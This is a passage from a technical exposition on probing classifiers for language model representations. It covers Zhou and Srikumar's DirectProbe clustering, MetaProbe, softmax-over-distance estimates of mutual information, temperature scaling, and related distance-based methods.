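Here, a temperature of 2.35 would raise the bound for A to 0.714 bits and restore the correct ranking. But a calibrated probe can also reverse a ranking. Suppose the probe for A gives the correct 0.95 to 0.05 split on half of the representations and assigns 0.5 to each label on the other half, where the two labels are equally common across that half as a whole. This probe is calibrated, but it recovers only 0.714/2 = 0.357 bits, so B again ranks higher. No temperature can correct this, because the loss comes from giving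 the same prediction to representations with different label probabilities.

Such reversals also happen in practice, as in the six languages where BERT's estimated part-of-speech gain over fastText was negative.

Better probes make a reversal less likely, but lower bounds alone cannot prove that A carries more information than B. That would require a lower bound for A above an upper bound for B. Without further assumptions or evidence about B, the only upper bound is the label entropy H(Y), which no valid lower bound for A can exceed. Agreement between many different probes, like the 21 that all ranked RoBERTa-base first, makes a ranking more credible but doesn't prove it, since all the probes could miss the same information.

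The estimate's dependence on the classifier and its training is less of a problem if the question is which representation is more useful to linear predictors. It then doesn't matter what a nonlinear probe could have found, although the weight penalty and the amount of data still affect the estimate.

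## DirectProbe: grouping labelled points instead of training a classifier

Training a probe selects one of the many classifiers that fit the labelled data. Zhou and Srikumar propose studying all of these classifiers together. Their method, DirectProbe, groups the labelled representations and measures the gaps between the groups, because a classifier that fits the data has to place its boundaries roughly in those gaps.

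### The set of classifiers that fit the data

The idea builds on the version space, a concept from Mitchell (1982). Given a class of classifiers, the version space contains those that label every training example correctly. Zhou and Srikumar allow for some errors, since annotations can be wrong. Let D be the labelled representations, 𝓗 the class of all classifiers of interest, linear or not, and err(h, D) the share of D that classifier h gets wrong. The ε-version space is

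$$\mathrm{VS}_\varepsilon = \{\,h\in\mathcal{H} : \mathrm{err}(h, D)\leq\varepsilon\,\}$$

This set doesn't depend on any training procedure. Zhou and Srikumar expect a larger set to make learning easier, because more classifiers would be acceptable.

Nobody can list the members of this set. If a straight line separates two groups of points with room to spare, so does every slightly tilted version of it, and so do infinitely many curves. Zhou and Srikumar therefore look for the places where boundaries can go. They divide the training points into clusters that meet three conditions:

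1. All the points in a cluster have the same label.
2. The convex hulls of clusters with different labels don't overlap. (In the plane, the convex hull of some points is the area inside a rubber band stretched around them.)
3. There are as few clusters as possible. Otherwise every point could be a cluster by itself.

Points with the same label can form several clusters. The gaps between clusters only approximate the version space, because a classifier can fit every training point and still have a decision boundary that crosses an empty region inside a cluster's convex hull.

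### The clustering algorithm

DirectProbe builds the clusters from the bottom up:

1. Make every labelled point its own cluster.
2. Find the closest pair of clusters with the same label, measured between their centroids (average positions), and ignore flagged pairs.
3. Merge the pair if the convex hull of the result overlaps no cluster with a different label. Otherwise flag the pair.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until no unflagged pair is left.

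Two hulls are separate exactly when some flat boundary has one on each side. The overlap check is therefore a linear program, a search for a vector w and a number b that satisfy a list of linear inequalities:

$$w\cdot x+b\geq 1 \ \text{ for all } x \text{ in one cluster}, \qquad w\cdot x+b\leq -1 \ \text{ for all } x \text{ in the other}$$

If a solution exists, the hulls don't overlap.

Suppose label A has points at (0, 0), (1, 0) and (6, 0), and label B has points at (3, 1), (3, −1) and (4, 2). The algorithm considers four merges:

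| Step | Clusters to merge | Distance between centroids | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A: (0, 0) and (1, 0) | 1.00 | Merge |
| 2 | B: (3, 1) and (4, 2) | 1.41 | Merge |
| 3 | B: the pair from step 2 and (3, −1) | 2.55 | Merge |
| 4 | A: the pair from step 1 and (6, 0) | 5.50 | Flag, because the hulls overlap |

In step 4, the merged A cluster would stretch from (0, 0) to (6, 0) and cut through the B triangle, so the linear program has no solution. The point (3, 0) lies halfway between (0, 0) and (6, 0), so w·x + b would have to be at least 1 there. It also lies halfway between (3, 1) and (3, −1), so the same expression would have to be at most −1. The algorithm stops with three clusters for two labels, and no straight line separates A from B.

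Zhou and Srikumar suggest that clusters of one or two points could be treated as noise, though they kept every cluster in their experiments. Dropping the lone A point at (6, 0) would leave two clusters and correspond to an ε of 1/6.

The procedure is greedy and doesn't guarantee the smallest number of clusters. But if the labels' full hulls don't overlap, no merge can fail, because the hull of some of a label's points lies inside the hull of all of them. The algorithm always ends with one cluster per label in that case. So the number of clusters equals the number of labels exactly when a flat boundary separates every pair of labels.

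### Counting clusters

Zhou and Srikumar applied DirectProbe to BERT-base, BERT-large, RoBERTa-base, RoBERTa-large and ELMo. They used five kinds of label: parts of speech, the semantic role and semantic function of a preposition, the semantic relation between two nouns, and the grammatical dependency between two words. For the 17 part-of-speech labels, DirectProbe found 1,487 clusters in RoBERTa-large and 17 in each of the other representations. For the other four kinds of label, it found one cluster per label in every representation.

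As a check, they fitted a linear support vector machine (SVM), which finds the flat boundary with the widest gap on either side. It fitted the part-of-speech training data perfectly for the four representations with 17 clusters and reached 99.97% on RoBERTa-large, which is about five errors in 16,860 training words. Since a representation can have well over a thousand extra clusters when the SVM gets only a few words wrong, the number of clusters shows whether the labels are separable but is a poor measure of how far they are from separable.

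The number of clusters doesn't predict accuracy on new words either. The best trained probe scored 94.25% on RoBERTa-large, which had 1,487 clusters, and 89.54% on BERT-large, which had 17. Zhou and Srikumar acknowledge that separable labels don't guarantee that a task is easy or that a linear probe is the best choice. For parts of speech, a network with a hidden layer did best on all five representations.

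### Distances between clusters

Once the clusters are final, Zhou and Srikumar measure the distance between the convex hulls of two clusters. They fit a linear SVM to the two clusters and double its margin, the distance from the boundary to the nearest point. In the six-point example, the B triangle is 2 units from the A pair and 2.53 from the lone A point, so the minimum distance between labels is 2. An SVM is a trained linear classifier, but the boundary with the widest margin is unique, so the result doesn't depend on random initial weights.

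They compared BERT-base's last layer before and after fine-tuning on each task:

| Label | Minimum distance, before | Minimum distance, after | Best accuracy, before | Best accuracy, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preposition role | 0.778 | 4.231 | 77.51% | 81.62% |
| Preposition function | 0.333 | 2.686 | 86.13% | 88.40% |
| Part of speech | 0.301 | 0.770 | 93.59% | 95.95% |
| Semantic relation | 0.421 | 4.734 | 86.85% | 90.03% |
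| Dependency | 0.345 | 1.075 | 91.52% | 94.82% |

The 93.59% for parts of speech may be an error, because elsewhere in the paper that figure is the accuracy of a rule based on the nearest cluster, and the best trained probe scores 94.11%. Accuracy rises with fine-tuning whichever figure is correct.

Distance and accuracy rose together on every task, but not in proportion. The minimum distance for preposition functions grew eightfold and accuracy rose by 2.27 points, while the distance for dependencies grew threefold and accuracy rose by 3.30 points. Across BERT-base's twelve layers, both quantities rose and then fell. Zhou and Srikumar describe the two as correlated, but without a simple linear relationship.

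#### Where the errors fall

They also tested whether nearby labels are easier to confuse. They divided the range of distances between labels into three equal bins and counted how many of the best probe's errors fell on label pairs in each. The last column, calculated from the published counts, gives the share of all label pairs that the smallest-distance bin contains:

| Label | Errors in the smallest-distance bin | Label pairs in that bin |
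|---|---|---|
| Preposition role | 97.17% | 54% |
| Preposition function | 96.88% | 42% |
| Part of speech | 99.19% | 75% |
| Semantic relation | 93.20% | 44% |
| Dependency | 99.97% | 86% |

The dependency result is the least informative, although it looks the most impressive, because 86% of errors would fall in that bin if errors were spread evenly over pairs. Semantic relations provide better evidence: the small bin has 93.2% of the errors and the medium bin has 6.8%, even though each contains 20 pairs.

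Label frequency could explain part of this pattern. Adding a point to a cluster can only enlarge its hull, so common labels tend to be closer to their neighbours. Common labels also have more test examples, and so more opportunities for error.

### Taking the label of the nearest cluster

The clusters also provide a classifier. A new point takes the label of the nearest cluster, measured to its convex hull. Zhou and Srikumar propose the accuracy of this rule as a benchmark for a representation and as a prediction of how well the best trained classifier will do. The last column gives the range of the rule's shortfall over all five representations:

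| Label | Best trained probe, BERT-base | Nearest cluster, BERT-base | Shortfall, five representations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preposition role | 77.48% | 76.58% | 0.7–3.5 points |
| Preposition function | 86.30% | 86.21% | 0.1–3.7 points |
| Part of speech | 94.11% | 93.59% | 0.2–1.9 points |
| Semantic relation | 86.43% | 80.27% | 5.4–8.8 points |
| Dependency | 91.52% | 87.49% | 4.0–6.1 points |

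The rule always did better than copying the label of the single nearest point, but it never matched the best trained probe. It fell furthest short on the two tasks that classify pairs of words or phrases, where the representation is two joined vectors.

The nearest-cluster rule predicts rankings fairly well. On four of the five tasks, it identified the representation on which trained probes did best, and on dependencies the top two were almost tied. But it underrated RoBERTa-large, which had the largest shortfall relative to trained probes on every task except parts of speech. On semantic relations, RoBERTa-large ranked third of five and ELMo last with trained probes, but they swapped places under the nearest-cluster rule. Like any trained probe, the rule is a particular classifier that suits some representations better than others.

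The rule can also flag questionable annotations. In the phrase "our new mobile number", the annotators labelled "our" as Gestalt, a broad category for a whole and its parts or properties. In BERT-base's representation, the word was nearest to Possessor, a subcategory for owned things with monetary value. Either label is defensible, depending on whether a phone number counts as property.

### Running time

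Zhou and Srikumar timed DirectProbe on BERT-base against their full search over classifiers, on the same machine:

| Label | Clustering | Labelling the test set | Choosing classifier settings | Training and testing classifiers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preposition role | 1 min | 7 min | 1.5 hours | 1 hour |
| Preposition function | 1.5 min | 5.5 min | 1 hour | 1 hour |
| Part of speech | 14 min | 43 min | 3.5 hours | 2 hours |
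| Semantic relation | 10 min | 22 min | 50 min | 1 hour |
| Dependency | 3 hours | 3 hours | 20 hours | 11 hours |

In total, DirectProbe was between 3 and 19 times faster than a thorough search over classifiers, but it does not save time compared with running a single classifier. If the hour for preposition roles includes all 210 runs (21 classifiers, ten times each), one run took about 17 seconds on average, against 8 minutes for DirectProbe.

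DirectProbe also scales badly. In *METAPROBE*, Zhou and Srikumar (2023) describe it as extremely slow with more than 20,000 training examples, though they expect that better engineering could speed it up. By comparison, the part-of-speech data that Voita and Titov used to measure description length had 950,028 words.

### Separation that comes from high dimension

In a space with many dimensions, a flat boundary can separate almost any small set of points, whatever their labels. The following argument is an inference from the published sizes of the datasets and representations, not a result that Zhou and Srikumar report.

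Take d + 1 points in d dimensions, in general position (no three on a line, no four on a plane, and so on). Give each point i a value sᵢ of 1 or −1 according to its label, and look for a boundary that satisfies

$$w\cdot x_i+b=s_i \quad \text{for } i=1,\dots,d+1$$

These are d + 1 independent equations in d + 1 unknowns, the d entries of w and the number b, so a solution exists for every choice of labels, including random ones. The same holds for fewer points.

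BERT-base has 768 dimensions, so two labels with up to 769 points between them separate automatically. The preposition-role data have 4,282 examples and 46 labels, an average of about 93 examples per label and 186 per pair. Some labels are far more common than others, but at least 79% of the 1,035 pairs have 769 points or fewer however the examples are distributed. Finding 46 clusters for 46 roles is therefore weak evidence that BERT-base organises its vectors by role, because most pairs would also separate if the labels were randomly shuffled.

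The objection is weaker for parts of speech, where an average pair of labels has about 1,984 examples. By Cover's function-counting theorem, a random labelling of 2(d + 1) points in general position is separable half the time, and the chance drops quickly as points are added. That threshold is 1,538 points for BERT-base, so the 17 clusters reflect some structure in the vectors. For the 1,024-dimensional representations, it is 2,050 points, so only the most common labels provide a real test.

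Zhou and Srikumar (2021), in *A Closer Look at How Fine-tuning Changes BERT*, provide figures that bear on this. They ran DirectProbe on five sizes of BERT before fine-tuning and trained two-layer networks for comparison:

| Model | Dimensions | Part-of-speech clusters (17 labels) | Part-of-speech accuracy | Role clusters (46 labels) | Role accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny | 128 | 3,936 | 90.76% | 46 | 58.38% |
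| Mini | 256 | 2,429 | 93.81% | 46 | 68.05% |
| Small | 512 | 17 | 94.26% | 46 | 74.22% |
| Medium | 512 | 17 | 94.40% | 46 | 76.28% |
| Base | 768 | 17 | 93.39% | 46 | 74.49% |

Preposition roles were separable at every size, even in the tiny model, where the probe got over 40% of test examples wrong. Parts of speech, with many more examples per label, became separable only at 512 dimensions. The probe on the mini model, which had 2,429 clusters, scored slightly higher than the probe on the base model, which had 17. This pattern is what we would expect from the counting argument, but the models also differ in depth, so dimension isn't the only possible cause.

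High dimension doesn't guarantee that all of a task's labels can be separated. On TREC-50, a set of 5,452 questions sorted into 50 types, none of the models produced 50 clusters, even after fine-tuning. A few common question types could exceed the limit, and no boundary could separate two identical questions with different labels.

### Distances that grow with the vectors

Distances have a different weakness because they depend on the scale of the vectors. If fine-tuning multiplied every vector by 5.44, the minimum distance between preposition roles would rise from 0.778 to 4.231, but nothing else about the arrangement would change. Every classifier that fitted the old points would correspond to exactly one that fits the new points, so the version space would be no larger. This is also an inference from the published figures. The same problem affects comparisons between layers or networks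 whose vectors differ in length.

The fine-tuning study gives good evidence that stretching isn't the whole explanation. Zhou and Srikumar fine-tuned BERT-base on three tasks and measured the distance from each of the 40 preposition functions to its nearest neighbour:

| Fine-tuned on | Distances that rose | Distances that fell | Average change | Accuracy on functions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | – | – | – | 87.75% |
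| Preposition functions | 40 | 0 | +5.29 | 89.58% |
| Preposition roles | 27 | 13 | +1.02 | 88.53% |
| Parts of speech | 0 | 40 | −1.68 | 83.24% |

In the model fine-tuned on roles, the distances did not all move in the same direction, so multiplying every vector by the same number cannot fully explain the changes. Part-of-speech tagging gives all prepositions the same tag, so it makes sense that training on it drew the functions closer together. Accuracy also follows the average change in distance across the four rows.

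In another test, they clustered the training and test sets separately and correlated the two lists of distances between labels. Stretching both sets equally would not change this correlation, but fine-tuning lowered it from 0.82 to 0.52 for roles and from 0.97 to 0.70 for parts of speech. After fine-tuning, the distances between training clusters were therefore a less reliable guide to the distances in new examples. Accuracy still rose in 24 of the 25 combinations of model and task. The exception was the small model on preposition functions, where accuracy fell from 86.26% to 85.08% and the correlation fell to 0.44, the lowest in the study.

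None of this shows how much of the increase from 0.778 to 4.231 comes from longer vectors. Dividing each distance by the average distance between points in the same cluster would remove the effect of uniform stretching.

### MetaProbe

MetaProbe uses DirectProbe's clusters to predict what trained classifiers will do. For each dataset and representation, Zhou and Srikumar trained 1,010 classifiers, from linear ones to networks with two hidden layers, and recorded the share that chose each label for a given point:

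$$P_{\text{pred}}(y|x)=\frac{1}{1010}\sum_{h}\mathbf{1}[h(x)=y]$$

The indicator 1[h(x) = y] is 1 when classifier h chooses label y and 0 otherwise. If 909 classifiers choose "noun", that label gets a probability of 0.9.

P_pred measures disagreement among classifiers rather than uncertainty about the label, so it is not an estimate of p(y|x). If a point has a 0.9 chance of being a noun, all 1,010 classifiers could still choose "noun", which would make P_pred equal to 1 for that label. If P_pred were then used as q, the cross-entropy would be infinite as soon as another label occurred.

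MetaProbe is a linear model that scores how well a point fits each of the ten nearest clusters. Its inputs describe the cluster's size and spread, the point's distance from it, and how much the layout would change if the point joined it, such as how far the boundary with a neighbouring cluster would move. Zhou and Srikumar trained the model to match P_pred on 20,000 artificial points, each lying between two random training points.

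They then trained one set of weights on preposition, part-of-speech and question-type data with two RoBERTa models, and applied it to new tasks with ELMo and DistilBERT. The new tasks still needed labelled examples to form the clusters. MetaProbe beat the nearest-single-point rule in nine of ten cases. A linear probe trained separately for each case beat MetaProbe in seven, by at most 3.5 points, and tied with it in one.

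Zhou and Srikumar conclude that classifiers rely on similar geometric patterns across tasks and representations. Their main comparison is indirect because it shows that MetaProbe and the classifiers have similar accuracy on annotated labels, but two predictors that are each 75% accurate could still disagree on half of the examples. The similarity of MetaProbe's weights is more direct evidence. After MetaProbe was trained separately on ten combinations of dataset and representation, the correlations between the resulting weights ranged from 0.57 to 0.97.

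The weights also suggest that a classifier's decision depends on more than distance. Closeness to a cluster's centroid had one of the largest positive weights, 5.72, but the weight largest in magnitude, −12.19, was on how far a boundary would move if the point joined the cluster. A classifier is therefore less likely to choose a nearby label if adding the point to that label's cluster would move the boundary a lot. Removing the inputs about joining a cluster lowered accuracy by 41 points on one dataset of travel queries with DistilBERT, but by less than 10 on most of the others.

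## Turning distances into label probabilities with a softmax

DirectProbe labels a new point by its nearest cluster, which gives a single guess and no probabilities. In the discussion section of the same paper, Zhou and Srikumar suggest a way to get probabilities from the clusters. The negative distance from a test point to each cluster serves as that cluster's score, and a softmax normalises the scores. If d(x, Cᵢ) is the Euclidean distance from the representation x to the convex hull of cluster Cᵢ, then

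$$q(C_i|x) = \frac{e^{-d(x,C_i)}}{\sum_j e^{-d(x,C_j)}}$$

When every label has one cluster, the softmax over distances estimates p(y|x). Zhou and Srikumar write that their method can then "fit into the information theoretic analysis and yet avoid training a classifier".

The paper suggests this method in two sentences and reports no estimate in bits made with it. No later work seems to report one either. When Zhou and Srikumar studied fine-tuning, they used only the number of clusters and the distances between them. *A Critical Study of What Code-LLMs (Do Not) Learn* (2024) applies DirectProbe to models of program code and tabulates clusters, distances and accuracies. MetaProbe comes closest, because it turns cluster scores into a distribution over labels, but Zhou and Srikumar trained the weights used to compute those scores to imitate 1,010 classifiers.

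The published accuracies do imply a rough figure. Suppose q gives the nearest cluster's label a probability a, equal to the accuracy of the nearest-cluster rule, and splits the rest evenly among the other K − 1 labels. The cross-entropy is then

$$-a\log_2 a - (1-a)\log_2\frac{1-a}{K-1}$$

For BERT-base, the rule is 93.59% accurate on 17 parts of speech and 76.58% on 46 preposition roles, which gives about 0.60 and 2.07 bits. A softmax over distances could do better because it can be less confident about points between two clusters, but the result depends on several choices that the proposal leaves open.

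### Several clusters for one label

DirectProbe nearly always found one cluster per label, so the softmax usually has nothing to combine. The exception was parts of speech in RoBERTa-large.

When a label has several clusters, one could add up their probabilities or use only the nearest cluster. Suppose label A has two clusters, each at a distance of 1.2 from a point, and label B has one at a distance of 1. Adding gives A a probability of 2e^(−1.2)/(2e^(−1.2) + e^(−1)) = 0.621, while using the nearest cluster of each label gives A 0.450. Adding favours labels with many clusters, since splitting a cluster into two at the same distance doubles its weight. Using the nearest cluster always predicts the same label as DirectProbe's own classifier, but a single mislabelled point that forms its own cluster can then decide the prediction.

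MetaProbe adds the raw scores before the softmax, which wouldn't work if the scores were negative distances. A label with clusters at distances of 1 and 5 would get a total of −6, which is lower than the −3 for a label with one cluster at a distance of 3, even though the first label has the nearest cluster.

A better choice is to add the probabilities but weight each cluster by its number of training points, nᵢ. With a temperature T, the formula becomes

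$$q(y|x) = \frac{\sum_{i:\,C_i \text{ has label } y} n_i\, e^{-d(x,C_i)/T}}{\sum_j n_j\, e^{-d(x,C_j)/T}}$$

Splitting a cluster now leaves its total weight unchanged, and a cluster of one point has much less weight. Snell, Swersky and Zemel (2017), in *Prototypical Networks for Few-shot Learning*, derive the same kind of weighting from a mixture model in which each cluster generates a fixed share of the points.

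The weights also account for label frequencies, because the sizes of a label's clusters add up to its number of training examples. At a very high temperature, the distances stop mattering and q becomes the label frequencies, which gives a bound of 0 bits on the mutual information. Without the weights, q would become uniform. If one of two labels makes up 90% of the data, H(Y) is 0.469 bits and a uniform prediction has a cross-entropy of 1 bit, so the bound would be −0.531 bits.

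Common labels tend to have larger hulls, so the distances already favour them to some extent. The weights could count this advantage twice, which is a reason to check them on validation data.

### The choice of temperature

The formula that Zhou and Srikumar describe has no temperature, which is the same as setting T to 1. The probabilities then depend on the units of the vectors. Consider two equally common labels and test points that each lie at a distance of 1 from the nearer cluster and 2 from the other. The nearer cluster has the right label 90% of the time. These are the results with T = 1, with costs and bounds in bits:

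| Vectors | Distances | q for the nearer label | Cross-entropy | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1 and 2 | 0.731 | 0.596 | 0.404 |
| Multiplied by 10 | 10 and 20 | 0.99995 | 1.443 | −0.443 |
| Divided by 10 | 0.1 and 0.2 | 0.525 | 0.944 | 0.056 |

The nearest cluster never changes, so accuracy is 90% in every row, and rescaling the vectors doesn't change the information they contain. But the estimate ranges from −0.443 to 0.404 bits. The softmax gives the correct probability of 0.9 when the scores differ by ln 9 = 2.197, so the best temperature is 1/2.197 = 0.455 for the original vectors, 4.55 for the larger ones and 0.0455 for the smaller ones. With those temperatures, the bound is 0.531 bits in all three cases.

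Real representations differ in scale enough to affect the softmax probabilities. *A Critical Study of What Code-LLMs (Do Not) Learn* reports results for layer 5 of two code models, CodeBERT and GraphCodeBERT, with five labels for the distance between tokens in a program's syntax tree. The average distance between clusters was 1.09 in CodeBERT and 3.99 in GraphCodeBERT, yet the two models' accuracies on each label differed by at most 2 percentage points. If a point touches one cluster and lies at the average distance from another, a two-label softmax with T = 1 gives the nearer label a probability of 0.748 in CodeBERT and 0.982 in GraphCodeBERT. Comparing the models in bits at T = 1 would largely reflect this difference in scale.

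The same problem arises in few-shot learning, where a classifier sees only a few examples of each label. In *TADAM*, Oreshkin, Rodriguez and Lacoste (2018) multiply the distances by a scale α, which is 1/T. They argue that the best α depends on the dataset, the distance measure and the task, and that it can be chosen on validation data. They report that scaling improved accuracy by up to 14% for certain distance measures. The gain arises because they train the network through the softmax, so α affects what the network learns. With a frozen representation and one equally weighted cluster per label, the temperature changes the number of bits but can't change the accuracy.

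The temperature T has to be fitted on labelled points that DirectProbe didn't cluster. Every training point lies inside its own cluster, at a distance of 0, and at a positive distance from every cluster with another label. Lowering T towards 0 therefore drives the training loss to 0 for any separable labels, including random ones, and the apparent information rises to H(Y). Each representation also needs its own temperature. Zhou and Srikumar found, for example, that fine-tuning moves clusters by different amounts and in different directions, so a temperature chosen before fine-tuning may not suit the representation afterwards.

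### Guarantees that carry over

For the distance softmax, H(Y) minus the cross-entropy is still a lower bound on mutual information, provided the clusters, weights and temperature are chosen without using the test examples. The bound can be negative, as it is for the rescaled vectors.

A softmax with a fixed temperature is a predictive family with one member. Xu and colleagues require a predictive family to include the option to ignore the representation. This family lacks that option, so its V-information can be negative. *Probing for the Usage of Grammatical Number* (2022) gives the range of V-information as 0 to the V-entropy of the label, but the V-information for the one-member family in the second row of the table is −0.443 bits.

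Adding every constant predictor to the family restores the guarantee. The best member is then either the softmax or the predictor that always gives the label frequencies, so

$$I_V(X\to Y) = \max\left(0,\ H(Y) - H_q(Y|X)\right)$$

This means reporting 0 whenever the bound is negative. Reporting the negative number as well is more informative, since it shows that the probabilities are badly scaled or that the nearest clusters are misleading about the label.

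### Using the softmax in an online code

A distance softmax could replace the probes that Alice and Bob train after each block of an online code. But if the distances are measured to convex hulls, the clusters have to change as labels arrive. A new noun that falls inside the hull of the verbs breaks the rule that hulls can't overlap, so Alice and Bob would both have to recluster. DirectProbe is too slow for this on a dataset as large as Voita and Titov's.

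Centroids are much easier to update. When the nth example of a label arrives, with representation x, the label's centroid c moves by (x − c)/n, so Alice and Bob could even update after every word. They could choose the temperature without extra communication by picking the one that would have given the shortest code for the previous block.

A label that hasn't appeared yet has no cluster, so the softmax gives it a probability of 0 and its first occurrence would take infinitely many bits to send. Mixing 99% of the softmax with 1% of a uniform distribution solves this. With 45 tags, every label then takes at most log₂ 4,500 ≈ 12.1 bits, and the mixture adds at most 0.0145 bits for a label that already has a cluster.

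### What "without training" means

Zhou and Srikumar call the nearest-cluster rule a parameter-free classifier. It has no weights trained by gradient descent from a random start, but the method still involves fitting to data. The annotated labels determine the clusters, and the distance from a test point to a cluster comes from a trained linear SVM, like the ones that measure the gaps between clusters.

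A softmax needs the distance from each test example to every cluster. With 457 test examples and 46 clusters, the preposition-role task needs 21,022 distances. The dependency task needs 227,762, and the part-of-speech task with RoBERTa-large, which has 1,487 clusters, needs 6.4 million. If computing each distance requires training a separate SVM, this estimate trains far more classifiers than an ordinary probing study, even though it is called "classifier-free".

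These SVMs are less of a concern than a probe, though, because their results don't depend on a random seed. When each label has one cluster, the cross-entropy is a convex function of 1/T, so a simple search finds the best temperature T.

The method therefore involves some fitting, although it does not fit a probe by gradient descent. Its benefit over a linear probe is also small, because a linear probe hardly depends on its random start either.

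The method is not simple, even though it has no trained weights. For preposition roles on BERT-base, its clusters keep all 4,282 training vectors, or about 3.3 million numbers, while a linear probe has 35,328 weights, not counting the bias terms. The method can therefore memorise its training data, so the concern behind control tasks applies to it as well.

### Squared distance to centroids gives a linear classifier

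A simpler version of the softmax replaces each label's clusters with a single centroid, c_y, the average of all that label's training vectors, and squares the distance. Snell and colleagues show that this is a linear classifier. Expanding the square gives

$$-\frac{\|x-c_y\|^2}{T} = -\frac{\|x\|^2}{T} + \frac{2\,c_y^{\top}x}{T} - \frac{\|c_y\|^2}{T}$$

The first term is the same for every label, and adding a constant to every score doesn't change a softmax. What remains is a linear score, w_y·x + b_y, with

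$$w_y = \frac{2\,c_y}{T}, \qquad b_y = -\frac{\|c_y\|^2}{T}$$

Including the label frequencies adds ln p(y) to b_y. The predictor has the same form as a linear probe, except that the centroids and the temperature determine all its weights.

The centroid softmax therefore can't reveal more information than the best linear probe, apart from sampling error. It may still beat a linear probe trained on few examples, since it has much less freedom to overfit. On the square whose opposite corners share a label, both centroids lie at the middle, so the softmax always gives each label a probability of 0.5 and the bound is 0 bits.

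Distances to DirectProbe's clusters don't have this limit. On the square, the algorithm can merge the two A corners into a line segment, and must then leave the B corners separate. Each A corner is at distance 0 from the A cluster and 2 from the nearest B cluster, while each B corner is at distance 0 from its own cluster and √2 from the A segment. If the softmax uses the distance to each label's nearest cluster, with T = 1, the correct label gets probability 0.881 at the A corners and 0.804 at the B corners. The bound is then 0.75 bits, and it approaches 1 bit as T falls.

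#### The connection to Gaussian classes

The centroid softmax gives exactly the right probabilities under one assumption about the data. Suppose the representations of each label follow a Gaussian distribution around the label's centroid, with the same variance σ² in every direction and for every label. By Bayes' rule,

$$p(y|x) = \frac{p(y)\,e^{-\|x-c_y\|^2/2\sigma^2}}{\sum_k p(k)\,e^{-\|x-c_k\|^2/2\sigma^2}}$$

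The Gaussians' normalising constants are equal and cancel, leaving the softmax over squared distances, weighted by label frequencies, with T = 2σ². The KL divergence is therefore zero, and the bound equals the mutual information. Under this Gaussian assumption, one could compute the temperature from the average spread of points around their centroids instead of tuning it.

Snell and colleagues generalise this to a class of distance functions called Bregman divergences, each of which corresponds to a family of distributions. Choosing one of these distances therefore means assuming how the points of each label are distributed. The unsquared Euclidean distance in Zhou and Srikumar's proposal isn't a Bregman divergence, so this derivation doesn't cover it.

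### Prototypical networks, neighbourhood components and kernel regression

Several established methods use a softmax over distances. They differ in what they measure the distance to and in what they fit:

| Method | Distance to | Fitted with labels |
|---|---|---|
| Zhou and Srikumar's proposal | Convex hulls of clusters | Clusters; in practice, a temperature |
| Prototypical networks | One centroid per label, squared | Centroids and the network itself |
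| Neighbourhood components analysis | Every labelled point, squared, after a linear map | The linear map |
| Kernel regression | Every labelled point | The bandwidth, which acts as a temperature |

Snell and colleagues introduced prototypical networks for few-shot image classification. The method trains a network so that the centroid softmax works well on its output. On a task with five image categories and five examples of each, it reached 68.20% accuracy, compared with 49.79% for nearest-neighbour classification on the features of an ordinary image classifier. The two methods differ in several ways, but the gap is a reason to suspect that the centroid softmax will work less well in probing, where the representation is frozen and wasn't trained to make Euclidean distances meaningful. Snell and colleagues suggest that a linear classifier is enough for their method because the network can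 learn all the necessary nonlinearity, but a probing study can't train the network to do this.

They also consider using several prototypes per label, but note that this would need a separate procedure to divide each label's points into groups. DirectProbe is one such procedure.

Neighbourhood components analysis applies the softmax to distances from individual labelled points. To classify a point x, it gives each labelled point xᵢ a weight proportional to e^(−‖Ax − Axᵢ‖²), and a label's probability is the total weight of its points. Training adjusts the matrix A to increase the weight on neighbours that share each point's label. Because A can stretch some directions and shrink others, learning it sets both the distance measure and the softmax temperature.

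Kernel regression makes the same kind of prediction without learning A. With a Gaussian kernel,

$$q(y|x) = \frac{\sum_{i:\,y_i=y} e^{-\|x-x_i\|^2/T}}{\sum_{i} e^{-\|x-x_i\|^2/T}}$$

Oreshkin and colleagues describe matching networks, another few-shot method, as a form of kernel regression on labels. Unlike a softmax over centroids, kernel regression can converge to the true p(y|x) if the bandwidth shrinks at a suitable rate as the data grow. But in hundreds of dimensions, this may take an impractical number of examples.

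*ProtoTEx* (2022), a text classifier that explains its decisions with prototypes, uses ratios of distances instead of a softmax. A label twice as far away is half as probable, so distances of 1 and 2 give probabilities of 2/3 and 1/3 whatever the units, but this also fixes how confident the predictions are. Making probability inversely proportional to distance is the same as applying a softmax to the negative logarithm of the distance. A multiplier on that logarithm would play the role of 1/T, and a researcher would have to fit it to get well-calibrated probabilities. The rule also gives a probability of 1 to the label of any cluster that contains the point, which makes the cross-entropy infinite if that label is ever wrong.

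### Distances in high-dimensional embeddings

In high-dimensional spaces, distances tend to be similar. Suppose two labels have spherical Gaussian distributions in 768 dimensions, with a variance of 1 in each direction and centroids 6 apart. A typical point is √768 = 27.71 from its own centroid and √804 = 28.35 from the other, a difference of about 2%. The nearer centroid is still the correct one 99.9% of the time, because the two distances share almost all of their random variation.

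The similar distances mainly affect the probabilities. A softmax over the plain distances with T = 1 gives the right label a probability of only 0.655, and the ratio rule of *ProtoTEx* gives it 0.506. The correct log-odds for this typical point are (804 − 768)/2 = 18, which is a probability very close to 1. Lowering the temperature to 0.036 brings the softmax over plain distances close to the correct log-odds. High dimension therefore makes the default temperature a poor choice, but it doesn't by itself make the proposal fail.

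Unequal variation in different directions is a more serious problem. *Sparse Prototype Code Underlies Classification and Prediction Across Modalities* (Avidan, Lee and Sompolinsky, 2026) measured it in recent vision, language and audio models. The paper classified each example by its dot product with the unit-length centroids. The accuracy of this linear rule closely follows that of trained linear classifiers. With DINOv3, a 7-billion-parameter vision model, its average accuracy on 1,000 image categories was 85.5%.

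They then applied a random rotation to each category's examples around their centroid. This left the centroids and the amount of spread unchanged, but the spread no longer lined up with the directions of the centroids. Accuracy rose to 100%. In the original representation, a category's examples therefore vary especially along the directions that separate it from its rivals. The same was true for words in the language model Qwen3-32B, where the main rivals of "cookie" included "food" and "delicious".

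If the spread were spherical, a softmax over squared distances would make almost no errors on these data. Avidan and colleagues calculate that errors would appear only once the spread reached about 20 times the length of the centroid, and the actual spread is between 0.4 and 4.3 times that length.

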